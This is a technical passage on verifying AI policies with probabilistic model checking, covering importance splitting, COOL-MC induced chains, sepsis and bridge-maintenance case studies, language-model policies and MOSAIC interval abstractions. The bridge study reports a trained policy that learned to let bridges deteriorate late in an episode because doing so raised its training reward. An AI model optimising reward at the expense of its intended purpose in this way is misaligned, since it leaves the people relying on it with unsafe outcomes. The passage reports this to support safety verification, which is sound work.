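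The agent that always chooses careful reaches privileged with probability 0.0198, so about 198 of 10,000 runs get there. The engineer then starts 10,000 new runs from privileged, and about 2,030 of them reach harm. The estimated probability of harm is therefore 0.0198 × 0.203, or about 0.0040. Splitting saves few runs here because there is only one intermediate level. Suppose instead that harm required six stages, each with probability 0.1 regardless of the state in which it began. Then 10,000 runs per stage would estimate the one-in-a-million probability of harm to within about 7% (one standard error). Plain simulation would need about 185 million runs for the same precision.

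*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) also describes RESTART, a variant that copies a run when it reaches a higher level and merges the copies when they fall back. Each copy in which harm occurs must then count as only a fraction of a run.

The levels come from an importance function, which gives each state a score. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) defines the ideal score as one that ranks partial runs by their probability of eventually satisfying the formula. An engineer who knew this ranking would already know much of the answer, so in practice the score is a guess. If the engineer scored the software agent by the number of files it had edited, splitting would multiply long editing sessions and miss short runs that pass through the privileged state. Automatically generated scores can also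 be poor. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains that earlier automatic methods are ineffective when the rare event depends on unlikely timing, because their scores don't take the model's clocks into account.

For a language-model agent, splitting requires a snapshot of the environment and the full transcript at each level. The copies also need fresh random choices, or they will all repeat the same run.

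### Requirements that sampling handles badly

**Nested probability operators** multiply the number of runs. To check P≥0.95 [G ¬P≥0.2 [F harm]], the simulator must test the inner condition in the states that each outer run visits. Younes and Simmons estimate the total as the number of outer runs times the number of inner runs, so 1,000 of each makes a million. The outer test must also allow for wrong answers from the inner tests. If the inner threshold is 0.234 and the true probability from the state "privileged" is 0.23404, Hoeffding's bound gives about four billion runs for that state alone.

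These inner tests also require starting the system from any state on demand. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) covers deployed systems for which the engineer has only a fixed set of recorded runs. Its algorithm uses the part of each recording that follows a visit to the relevant state. It reports how strong the evidence is, and returns "don't know" if there are too few recordings.

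**Requirements without a time limit** are hard to check by simulation because a run that hasn't caused harm yet might still do so. The software agent avoids this problem because its runs end in done or harm with probability 1. For other systems, stopping every run after k steps gives only the probability of harm within k steps, which may be lower than the probability that harm ever occurs. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, point out that a large enough k can be exponential in the number of states.

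Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*, instead test whether success is still possible from the states that a run visits. They simulate further paths and end each one with a small probability at every step. Their guarantee holds only if the probability of success from each state is either zero or above a minimum that grows with the number of states. With their typical settings, this minimum is 1.7% for five states and exceeds 100% for 44 or more, so the guarantee no longer covers any useful case. A smaller stopping probability fixes this but makes the paths longer.

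**Unresolved choices in an MDP** leave the simulator without a rule for picking actions. If it chooses between fast and careful at random, it estimates a harm probability of about 0.023, but the maximum is 0.0426. Simulating many different policies helps only partly. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?* that this gives one-sided bounds and gets close to the optimum only if good policies are common. In a safety check, the "good" policies are the ones most likely to cause harm, and one dangerous policy among a million is easy to miss. Simulating a single trained agent avoids the problem.

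### Choosing between exact checking and sampling

Exact checking is the better choice if the model fits in memory after the available reductions, especially if the requirement is nested, covers all policies or has a very low threshold. Sampling is better if the model is too large or doesn't exist, provided that the policy is fixed, runs end, and the threshold is high enough to test with a practical number of runs. Sen and colleagues likewise recommend their method only where numerical methods are infeasible.

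The number of states alone doesn't settle the choice. Hérault and colleagues compared their sampling tool with PRISM on a protocol for philosophers who share forks at a table:

| Philosophers | States | Sampling | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 billion | 125 s | 12 s |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 387 s | 137 s |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 531 s | 2,470 s |
| 100 | not given | 8,364 s | out of memory |

PRISM was faster even with 10¹⁹ states because decision diagrams could exploit the regular structure of the protocol. The sampling tool used eight times as many runs as Hoeffding's bound requires, so a tighter bound would have made it much faster. But PRISM can prove the requirement, which was that someone eventually eats with probability 1, while sampling with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish a probability of 1 from 0.995.

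| | Exact checking | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Possible error | numerical or software error | also a wrong answer by chance, with probability up to δ |
| "Harm is impossible" | can prove or refute it | can only refute it |
| Starting states | all states at once | usually only the initial state |
| Policies | one or all | the ones simulated |

The chance of a wrong answer also grows with the number of requirements. If an engineer checks 20 requirements at 95% confidence each, the chance of at least one wrong answer can reach 64% when the checks are independent. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the engineer can divide δ by 20, which by Hoeffding's bound takes only about 1.8 times as many runs per requirement.

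## Checking a trained policy in a finite model of its environment

An engineer with a trained policy and a finite MDP of its environment can compute the policy's risk instead of estimating it from runs. The engineer records which action the policy picks in each state it can reach, then checks the resulting Markov chain. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool of the same name that automates these steps and uses Storm as its model checker.

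### Building the induced chain

COOL-MC takes a trained policy, a PCTL formula and an MDP in the PRISM language. A PRISM program declares variables and lists commands. Each command has an action name, a condition on the current state, and the possible updates with their probabilities. The software agent looks like this:

```
mdp
module agent
  // 0 planning, 1 editing, 2 privileged, 3 done, 4 harm
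  s : [0..4] init 0;
  [fast]    s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=1)  + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [careful] s=0  -> 0.99:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2);
  [step]    s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=0)  + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [step]    s=2  -> 0.8:(s'=0)  + 0.2:(s'=4);
  [step]    s>=3 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "done" = s=3;
label "harm" = s=4;
```

Here s' is the value of s in the next state. Two commands apply in planning, so the policy has a choice there and nowhere else. COOL-MC builds the induced chain as follows:

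1. It adds the initial state to the chain and attaches the state's labels.
2. It converts the state into the input that the policy expects, runs the policy and records the action.
3. It looks up that action in the PRISM program and adds every next state that the action can lead to, with its probability. It ignores all other actions.
4. It repeats these steps for each new state until it finds no more.
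5. It passes the finished chain to Storm, which checks the formula.

If the policy picks fast in planning, the tool adds the states editing and privileged, which follow planning with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It then adds done when it expands editing, and harm when it expands privileged. The chain has five states and eight transitions, compared with ten transitions in the MDP. The saving would be much larger if planning had a third action that started a second agent and led to a million further states, because the tool would build none of them for a policy that never chose that action.

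Because the tool only runs the network, the procedure works for any architecture, and a larger network only makes each query slower.

COOL-MC can also skip states that don't affect the formula. When it checks F harm, for example, it can skip states reached only after harm. A chain built for one formula may therefore lack states that another formula needs, so the engineer should build a new chain for each formula or turn this shortcut off.

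A network usually has one output for every action in the whole model, so it may pick an action that doesn't exist in the current state. COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. This rule can hide a fault. Suppose the software agent's network picks "step" in planning, where the available actions are "careful" and "fast". The tool substitutes "careful" and computes a harm probability of 0.4%, but the deployed program might crash or default to "fast". The result holds only if the deployed program handles invalid actions the same way.

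### How much smaller the chain is

Gross and colleagues trained policies for several small games and planning problems and compared each chain with its MDP. In the collision avoidance task, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Task | States, MDP → chain | Transitions, MDP → chain | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 14,760 → 130 | 89,506 → 377 | 0.3 s | 0 s |
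| Taxi | 8,576 → 252 | 39,608 → 507 | 5 s | 0 s |
| James Bond | 172,032 → 159,744 | 3.2 million → 1.1 million | 1,997 s | 0.3 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million → 1 million | 119 million → 29 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million → 2.99 million | 360 million → 89 million | 6,619 s | failed |

The taxi policy keeps to a few routes, so its chain has only 3% of the states in the MDP. The collision avoidance policy removes almost no states. On the smaller grid, its chain has exactly 100³ states, the number of ways three objects can occupy 100 squares. But the policy removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough to make the check possible on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, where Storm had run out of memory on the full MDP.

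Building the chain takes far longer than checking it, so an engineer planning a check should first estimate the building time by timing a few hundred policy queries and multiplying the average by the expected number of states.

Picking the optimal action in most states doesn't establish that a policy is safe, though measuring how often it does so takes less computation than model checking. In the 2026 paper on weight-space programming, a language model wrote the weights of small policy networks without training them. In one run, the language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement with the list rose to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met its safety requirement about fuel reserves. After receiving the model checker's result, the language model repaired the policy in one round. In the software agent example, a policy could pick the right action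 in four of its five states and still be wrong in planning, the only state where it has a choice.

Passing a check in one model also doesn't guarantee passing it in a changed model. Gross took six policies written for a taxi-like task with two transport jobs and tested them on a version with three. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and two didn't.

### Policies that choose at random

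Many training methods produce a policy that outputs a probability for each action and then draws one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled such policies by always taking the most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the construction to the random policy itself. The tool now follows every action that has a probability above zero, and then combines them:

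P(s, t) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × P(s, a, t)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that this action leads to state t. In an example from the paper, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2. No other action the policy uses leads to B, so the chain moves there with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

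Assuming that a policy always takes its most probable action can seriously understate the risk. Suppose the software agent picks careful with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4 each time it plans. Always picking careful gives a harm probability of 0.4%. The real policy moves to privileged with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046, and it causes harm with probability 0.0092/0.4862, or about 1.9%. A check that considered only the most probable action would therefore wrongly find that the policy meets a 1% limit.

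Gross and Spieker compared both constructions with a check of the full MDP, which gives the maximum probability over all policies:

| Property | Most probable action only | Random policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
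| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut changed the probability of a collision from 1 to 0, probably because the property has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step eventually leads to a collision.

The random policies reached every state in the MDP, because a network of this kind usually gives every action at least a tiny probability. The construction therefore saved no states, and it was hundreds of times slower than checking the full MDP, which requires no policy queries. An engineer whose MDP fits in memory should check the full MDP first, because if it passes, the policy queries are unnecessary. In these three examples the full check gave 1.0 each time, so it provided no information about the trained policy.

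### A policy for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must repeatedly adjust the treatment as the patient's condition changes. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built an MDP of this process from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and clustered similar patient conditions into states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Each transition probability is the share of recorded cases of a treatment in a given state that led to a particular next state.

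*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) translated this MDP into PRISM and trained a network to choose the treatment. The PRISM model identifies each state only by a number, because writing all the clinical values as PRISM variables produced files of several gigabytes. The network takes 47 clinical features as input, such as age, blood pressure and earlier doses, so before each query COOL-MC looks up the average values of the patient cluster that the state represents. It also uses these values to label states. For example, "high_sofa" marks the states in the top quarter of the SOFA score, a measure of organ dysfunction.

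The MDP has 717 states, including an extra initial state that distributes patients according to their condition on admission. The model was small enough for Storm to check in full, so Gross could compute what any treatment policy could achieve in it and what the trained policy achieved.

| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **All policies** | | |
| Highest possible survival | Pmax=? [F survived] | 0.8751 |
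| Lowest possible survival | Pmin=? [F survived] | 0.633 |
| Highest possible survival without severe organ dysfunction | Pmax=? [¬high_sofa U survived] | 0.4667 |
| Lowest possible risk of severe organ dysfunction | Pmin=? [F high_sofa] | 0.4428 |
| Lowest possible risk of low blood pressure | Pmin=? [F low_blood_pressure] | 0.5274 |
| Lowest possible probability of dying without severe organ dysfunction | Pmin=? [¬high_sofa U died] | 0.0504 |
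| **Trained policy** | | |
| Survival | P=? [F survived] | 0.8751 |
| Survival without any fluid or vasopressors | P=? [no_treatment U survived] | 0.2159 |
| Ever gives maximum fluid and no vasopressors | P=? [F max_fluid_only] | 0.5414 |
| Ever gives the maximum of both | P=? [F max_both] | 0.1029 |

The trained policy reaches the best possible survival probability, which mainly confirms that the network learned the optimal actions it was shown in training. Storm can return the policy that achieves a maximum, and Gross first trained the network to imitate that policy. During further training, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The chain still has all 717 states, but only 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

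The last three queries use labels for the policy's own actions and give information that a list of actions wouldn't. For example, the policy prescribes the maximum of both treatments in only 2.8% of states, but about 10% of patients reach one of those states.

A low probability in the table isn't always good for the patient. For example, a policy could lower the probability of "dying without severe organ dysfunction" by letting more patients develop severe organ dysfunction before they die. The figure of 0.0504 is a correct lower limit for every policy in the model, but the policy that attains it may be harmful.

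### Testing which inputs the policy uses

Gross pruned one input feature at a time to investigate how the network arrives at its decisions, which the survival probability doesn't show. Pruning sets all of an input's outgoing weights to zero, so the network behaves as if that input were always zero. COOL-MC then rebuilds the induced chain with the altered network, and Storm recomputes the survival probability. A larger drop means the policy depends more on that feature.

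The largest drop came from removing the amount of intravenous fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second test shuffled each feature's values between states and measured how much the network's choices changed. The earlier fluid dose was the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function. In the model, earlier doses and the patient's condition are closely linked, so such a rule can achieve the best possible survival, but it could fail for a patient whose earlier treatment was unusual.

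The evidence supports this concern but isn't conclusive. A feature can rank first in nearly every state while several others also influence the decision. Pruning gives the network combinations of inputs that it never received in training, which may cause part of the drop. Gross also reports that every patient eventually reaches a state where the earlier dose is the most important feature, but this adds little because almost all states have this property.

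The patient records date from 2001 to 2012, so the probabilities reflect how doctors treated sepsis then, and a change in standard care could change the transitions. If doctors gave a treatment fewer than about 20 times in a state, Choudhary and colleagues replaced its effects with the average effects of the more common treatments in that state. A dangerous treatment that doctors avoided therefore looks harmless in the MDP, and the "lowest possible survival" of 0.633 doesn't account for its danger.

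The estimated probabilities can be uncertain even for the more common treatments. If 10 of 40 recorded patients moved to a particular state, the estimate is 0.25, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.41. Storm's four decimal places reflect only the accuracy of its calculation, not that of the estimates it uses. Choudhary and colleagues state that their MDP is a benchmark for learning algorithms and shouldn't guide medical practice.

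### A policy for maintaining bridges

In the bridge-maintenance study by Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, the trained policy is clearly worse than the best possible one, unlike in the sepsis study. The model contains three bridges, each with a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, within a budget that renews every four years. The deterioration probabilities are largely invented, so the results describe the policy's behaviour in this model, not the risk to real bridges.

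The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The induced chain for the query "does any bridge ever fail?" has 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. The chain for the query "is any bridge ever in poor condition?" needed only 5,174 states, because the tool can stop following a path once a bridge is in poor condition.

Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55%. This meets a 5% limit, but checking the full MDP shows that some policy avoids failure entirely. An engineer who checked only the induced chain would learn that the trained policy meets the limit, but not how much safer it could be.

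Gross also tested whether the policy neglects maintenance towards the end of the 20 years, because failures after the last year don't count against it. COOL-MC can change a value that the policy receives without changing the environment, so Gross used it to make the policy always receive a year between 16 and 19. The failure probability rose to 7.5%, more than double the original. The policy had learned to let bridges deteriorate when it received a late year, which increases its reward in training but would be a poor plan for bridges that stay in use. In normal operation the policy receives the correct year, so the 7.5% doesn't measure its risk there.

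Two other tests seem to conflict on how much the condition of bridge 1 matters. The network's output reacted more strongly to it than to the condition of the other two bridges, even when only bridge 2 was in poor condition. But when Gross reduced the information about bridge 1 to three rough levels, the failure probability hardly changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. The first test measures how much the output reacts to small changes in an input, while the second measures the effect on failures, which is more informative for a safety decision.

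### Language models as policies

The same construction works for a language model if every state can be turned into a prompt and every reply into an action. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) added these two conversions to COOL-MC. A template combines a fixed description of the task with the values of the current state and an instruction to name one action. A parser then searches the reply for a valid action. If it finds none, it uses a default action or reports an error. The tool queries the language model once per reachable state and builds the chain from the replies.

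The researchers ran five small models on their own computer and tested them on three tasks. In the taxi task, the model had to reach a petrol station before running out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it had to cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid without falling into the water, and each move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the third task, it traded shares and had to avoid bankruptcy. The table shows the probability of the bad outcome, the number of states in the chain, and the time taken to build and check it. The last row shows results for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

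| Model | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
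| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| Trained policy | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, 0 s) | 0 (130 states, 0 s) |

Mistral's probability of 0 on Frozen Lake is the best number in that column, but its chain has only four states and ten transitions. A model that always answers "up" would produce the same numbers. Starting in the top row, it could slip left or right but would never leave the row, so it would never fall into the water or reach the goal. A second query for the probability of reaching the goal would have exposed this with almost no extra work.

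DeepSeek's safe outcome on the taxi task may be partly due to the parser's default, since two of its replies contained no valid action. The comparison with the trained taxi policy is also loose, because that policy had learned to deliver passengers and not just to reach a petrol station.

All five models are small and old, so the probabilities are weak evidence about current ones, but the query times remain relevant. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. Llama took about one second per state on the stock market task. Even at that speed, querying the model for every state in a chain of a million states would take about 12 days.

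In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied PCTL model checking with a tool like PRISM to the plans of language-model agents. They suggest learning a Markov chain from recorded runs. That would avoid writing an MDP by hand, but the chain would contain only behaviour that occurred in those runs.

### Conversation history and varying replies

Querying the model once per state is valid only if it always receives the same prompt in that state. For an agent that also receives a transcript, the state must include everything in the transcript that could affect the reply.

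For the software agent, this quickly becomes impractical. Each round from planning back to planning goes through either editing or privileged, so the number of possible histories doubles each time. After 20 rounds, planning has more than a million versions, each with its own prompt. A real transcript also contains file contents and error messages, which multiply the number further.

A designer can limit the growth by giving the agent less history. If the prompt lists only the last three rounds, planning has at most 15 versions, and the whole chain has at most 47 states instead of five. The prompt could instead contain a short summary, such as the number of failed edits. In both cases the deployed agent must receive the same shortened history as the agent in the check, because the result doesn't apply to an agent that runs with its full transcript.

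Gross and colleagues handled randomly drawn replies by fixing the random seed, which makes the replies repeatable but limits the result to that seed. Suppose the software agent answers "fast" to 40% of identical prompts. A single query then gives a chain with a harm probability of either 4.3% or 0.4%, depending on the reply, while the real probability is 1.9%.

If the software that runs the model reports the probability of each reply, the engineer can use the action probabilities in the formula for random policies. Ollama, which Gross and colleagues used, didn't report these probabilities at the time. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the generated text itself, which it represents as a Markov chain in PRISM.

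Without access to these probabilities, the engineer can repeat each prompt and count the replies. If 40 of 100 replies are "fast", the 95% interval for that choice runs from about 30% to 50%, and the harm probability lies between about 1.5% and 2.3%. Repeating each prompt 100 times multiplies the number of queries by 100. The chain may also grow, because the tool must follow every action that the model might choose, including actions that didn't appear in the sample.

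An agent that writes its own commands has an unlimited number of possible actions, which the parser must sort into the finite list in the MDP. If the parser treats deleting a temporary folder and deleting a database as the same action, "delete files", a harmless agent and a dangerous one can produce the same chain.

### What to record so that someone else can repeat the check

Anyone repeating a published check needs the original number of states and transitions as well as the probability. They should compare these counts first, since a difference shows that the model or the policy's choices differ. If the counts match but the probability doesn't, the cause may be the transition probabilities, the labels or the model checker's settings.

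| Part of the check | What to record |
|---|---|
| Environment model | The complete PRISM file and the value of every constant, such as the size of the grid or the fuel tank |
| Source of the probabilities | The version and dates of the data, the rules for grouping states and for rare actions, and which numbers are invented |
| Policy | The file with the weights; for a language model, the exact version, the software that ran it, the seed and all sampling settings |
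| Policy input | The order and scaling of the features, or the full prompt template, including any conversation history |
| Choice of action | Whether the check used the most probable action or all actions, and how it broke ties |
| Invalid actions | The parser, the default action, and how often the check used the default |
| Requirement | The exact formula and the definition of each label, such as "top quarter of the SOFA score" |
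| Induced chain | The number of states and transitions, the finished chain, and the policy's action or reply in every state |
| Model checker | The version, solution method, tolerance and hardware |
| Results | The probability for each query, including the probability that the policy completes its task |

Saving the finished chain is especially useful for language models, because a provider may change or withdraw a model. Anyone with the chain can still check the formula on it, and anyone with the recorded replies can test whether the parser read them correctly. For code in an online repository, the record should identify the exact revision. The sepsis and bridge studies both refer to the same named branch, whose contents can change after publication.

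## Checking neural-network controllers with continuous states

COOL-MC queries a policy once in every reachable state, which is impossible if the state contains continuous variables such as position and speed. A cart that balances a pole has four such variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Even a grid of 10¹² points, with 1,000 values for each variable, would leave out the states in between, where the network might choose a different action.

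A single starting state is easy to check up to a time limit. If each step has two possible outcomes, seven steps lead to at most 128 final states, and an ordinary Markov chain can contain them all. But a real pole can start at any angle within some range, so the engineer needs an answer for infinitely many starting states at once.

The solution is to compute with regions, such as "angle between 0 and 0.1, speed between −0.2 and 0". A region can stand for all its points if every result computed for it holds at each of them. When the checker can't compute the region of next states exactly, it must therefore use one that is too large. This makes the result less precise, but leaving out a possible next state could make it wrong. Regions are a form of abstraction, like the merged file-editing states earlier. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026),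 most verification methods for such policies use abstractions, and they differ in how explicitly they model feedback, uncertainty and time.

### How MOSAIC builds a finite model

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, an algorithm that turns a neural controller and its environment into a finite MDP. MOSAIC needs the network, an exact rule for the next state after each action, and a fault model. The faults are the only source of randomness. For example, a "sticky" action runs twice instead of once with a given probability.

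MOSAIC represents regions as boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable:

1. It covers the possible starting states with boxes.
2. For each box and action, it computes bounds on an extra network output that is negative exactly when the controller picks that action. If the upper bound is negative, the controller always picks the action in this box. If the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries again.
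3. For each piece and each possible fault, it computes a box that contains all the next states.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to the time limit, and stops following any box that contains a failure state.
5. PRISM computes the maximum probability of failure in the finished MDP.

Each choice in this MDP is a piece of a box. The controller is fixed, but the piece containing the real state is unknown, so the checker uses the worst case over all the pieces.

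### One step by hand

Suppose a robot is x metres from the edge of a platform and falls if x drops below 0. "Forward" moves it one metre towards the edge and "back" moves it one metre away. Each action is sticky with probability 0.2. The network computes the score

ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The robot moves forward if the score is positive and back otherwise, so its decision changes at x = 1.5.

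Let the starting region be 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. Interval arithmetic, which computes with the lowest and highest possible values, puts x − 1 between 0 and 2 and the score between −0.5 and 1.5. Both actions are possible in that range, so the checker splits the region at x = 2. In the upper half, the score is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the robot always moves forward. Both actions are still possible in the lower half, and another split at x = 1.5 separates them.

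| Piece | Action | Next region, probability 0.8 | Next region, probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | back | 2 to 2.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | forward | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 (failure) |
| 2 to 3 | forward | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The middle piece is the worst, so the probability of falling in one step is at most 0.2 from anywhere in the starting region.

Over two steps, the bound for the piece from 2 to 3 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, because its next region, 1 to 2, includes the dangerous middle piece. But a robot that starts at 2.2 moves to 1.2 and then backs away, so it can't fall in two steps. Cutting the piece at 2.5 fixes this: the part from 2 to 2.5 gets a bound of 0, and the rest keeps 0.16. MOSAIC refines its results in the same way, by splitting starting regions whose bound is too high and rebuilding the model from the new pieces.

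In this example, the decision changes exactly where the checker split the states. Usually it doesn't, so repeated halving leaves thin undecided pieces along the decision boundary. MOSAIC stops splitting at a chosen precision, and a sound model must allow both actions in the pieces that are still undecided.

Plain interval arithmetic also gets less precise in larger networks because it ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if h is between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic bounds h − h between −2 and 2, although the difference is always 0. MOSAIC therefore uses interval arithmetic only for the next states. For the network, it uses the Planet method, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines and so preserves part of the relationship between its input and output.

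Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a cart with a pole, which has four. The actions were sticky with probability 0.2, and each network had three layers of 64 neurons. With a limit of seven steps, the pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 refinements, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had up to 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound on the probability of failure was zero. However, training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so seven steps cover less than 1% of a full-length episode.

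### Controllers that choose at random

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) handle policies that output probabilities by labelling transitions with ranges. If an action's probability rises smoothly from 0.3 to 0.5 across a region, they label the transition with the range 0.3 to 0.5. Cutting the region until the policy is the same everywhere in each piece wouldn't work, because no finite number of cuts would make the probability constant.

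The result is an interval Markov model, in which each transition's probability has a lower and an upper limit instead of a fixed value. At every step, the actual probabilities can be any numbers within these limits that add up to 1. In an interval MDP, the checker considers the best or worst probabilities for each available choice.

To compute an upper bound on failure, the checker gives every next state its minimum probability. It then distributes what is left, starting with the next state from which failure is most likely and filling each one up to its limit. For a lower bound, it starts with the safest. In this example the minimums add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute:

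| Failure probability from the next state | Allowed range | Used for the upper bound | Used for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Result** | | **0.24** | **0.085** |

Repeating this calculation once per time step is called robust value iteration.

Ranges are also useful when the exact probabilities are unknown, which is why *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses an interval MDP. A range that starts at 0 needs extra care because the transition may not exist, and the graph searches used to check requirements without a time limit depend on which transitions exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that rounding outwards can create such ranges by enlarging a region's set of possible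 next states, which adds transitions that never appeared in the sampled data.

### Finding the ranges and choosing the cuts

Bacci and Parker find the ranges with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear expression when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1, depending on whether the ReLU's input is positive. Everything else in the network is linear, so a solver can find the highest and lowest score of each action over the region. A policy with three actions needs six optimisations per region.

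The network converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which isn't linear. An upper bound on an action's probability comes from combining its highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions. If "forward" has a score between 0 and 1 and "back" has one between −1 and 0, the probability of "forward" is between 0.5 and 0.88. The true range may be narrower, since the extreme scores may occur at different points of the region. The formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the lowest score for the other actions, instead of the lowest score itself. For two actions that both always score 0, it gives an upper bound of 0.27, although the true probability is 0.5, so anyone reimplementing this step should derive the formula again.

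If the range for any action is wider than a chosen limit, the algorithm splits the region. MOSAIC always halves the longest side, but the 2022 method looks for a cut that separates points where the action is likely from points where it is unlikely. It samples 1,000 points, queries the policy at each, and tries cuts in several directions. It picks the cut with the lowest cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the two sides match the sampled probabilities. If the samples already show that the range is too wide, the algorithm can save time by splitting the region without running the optimiser.

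Regions can also have more general shapes than boxes. Octagons add diagonal edges, and template polyhedra have edges in any fixed set of directions. For one region of a cruise-control task, the algorithm needed 450 boxes, 334 octagons or 25 template polyhedra.

### A correct bound of 63% for a safe controller

To save time, the algorithm can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The 2022 experiments used three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from hitting the one in front, and balancing a pendulum. The table shows a selection of the results, which Bacci and Parker obtained on a four-core PC. The results are model sizes, running times and upper bounds on the probability of failure, and the table also lists the time limits.

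| Task | Steps | Shape | Merging | Bound | States | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | boxes | yes | 0.63 | 7,796 | 30 |
| | 20 | boxes | no | 0.006 | 23,337 | 91 |
| | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 6,273 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | yes | 0.084 | 10,702 | 85 |
| | 7 | templates | yes | 0.47 | 9,234 | 70 |
| | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 |
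| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | yes | 0.057 | 14,726 | 71 |

The octagons prove that the ball controller never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from the boxes is correct but too loose to be useful. The boxes had grown so large that they overlapped with the failure states. Template polyhedra did worst on cruise control with merging, even though they describe the policy with far fewer regions, perhaps because those regions are large and eventually overlap with the failure states too.

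Boxes can grow even when the real set of states doesn't. The state of a swinging system rotates when position is plotted against speed. Suppose a square region with sides of length 1 turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of length 1.41. The checker then turns this larger box, so the sides grow to 2 at the next step, 11 after seven steps and 1,024 after 20. An octagon with edges at 45 degrees fits the turned square exactly, so it wouldn't grow.

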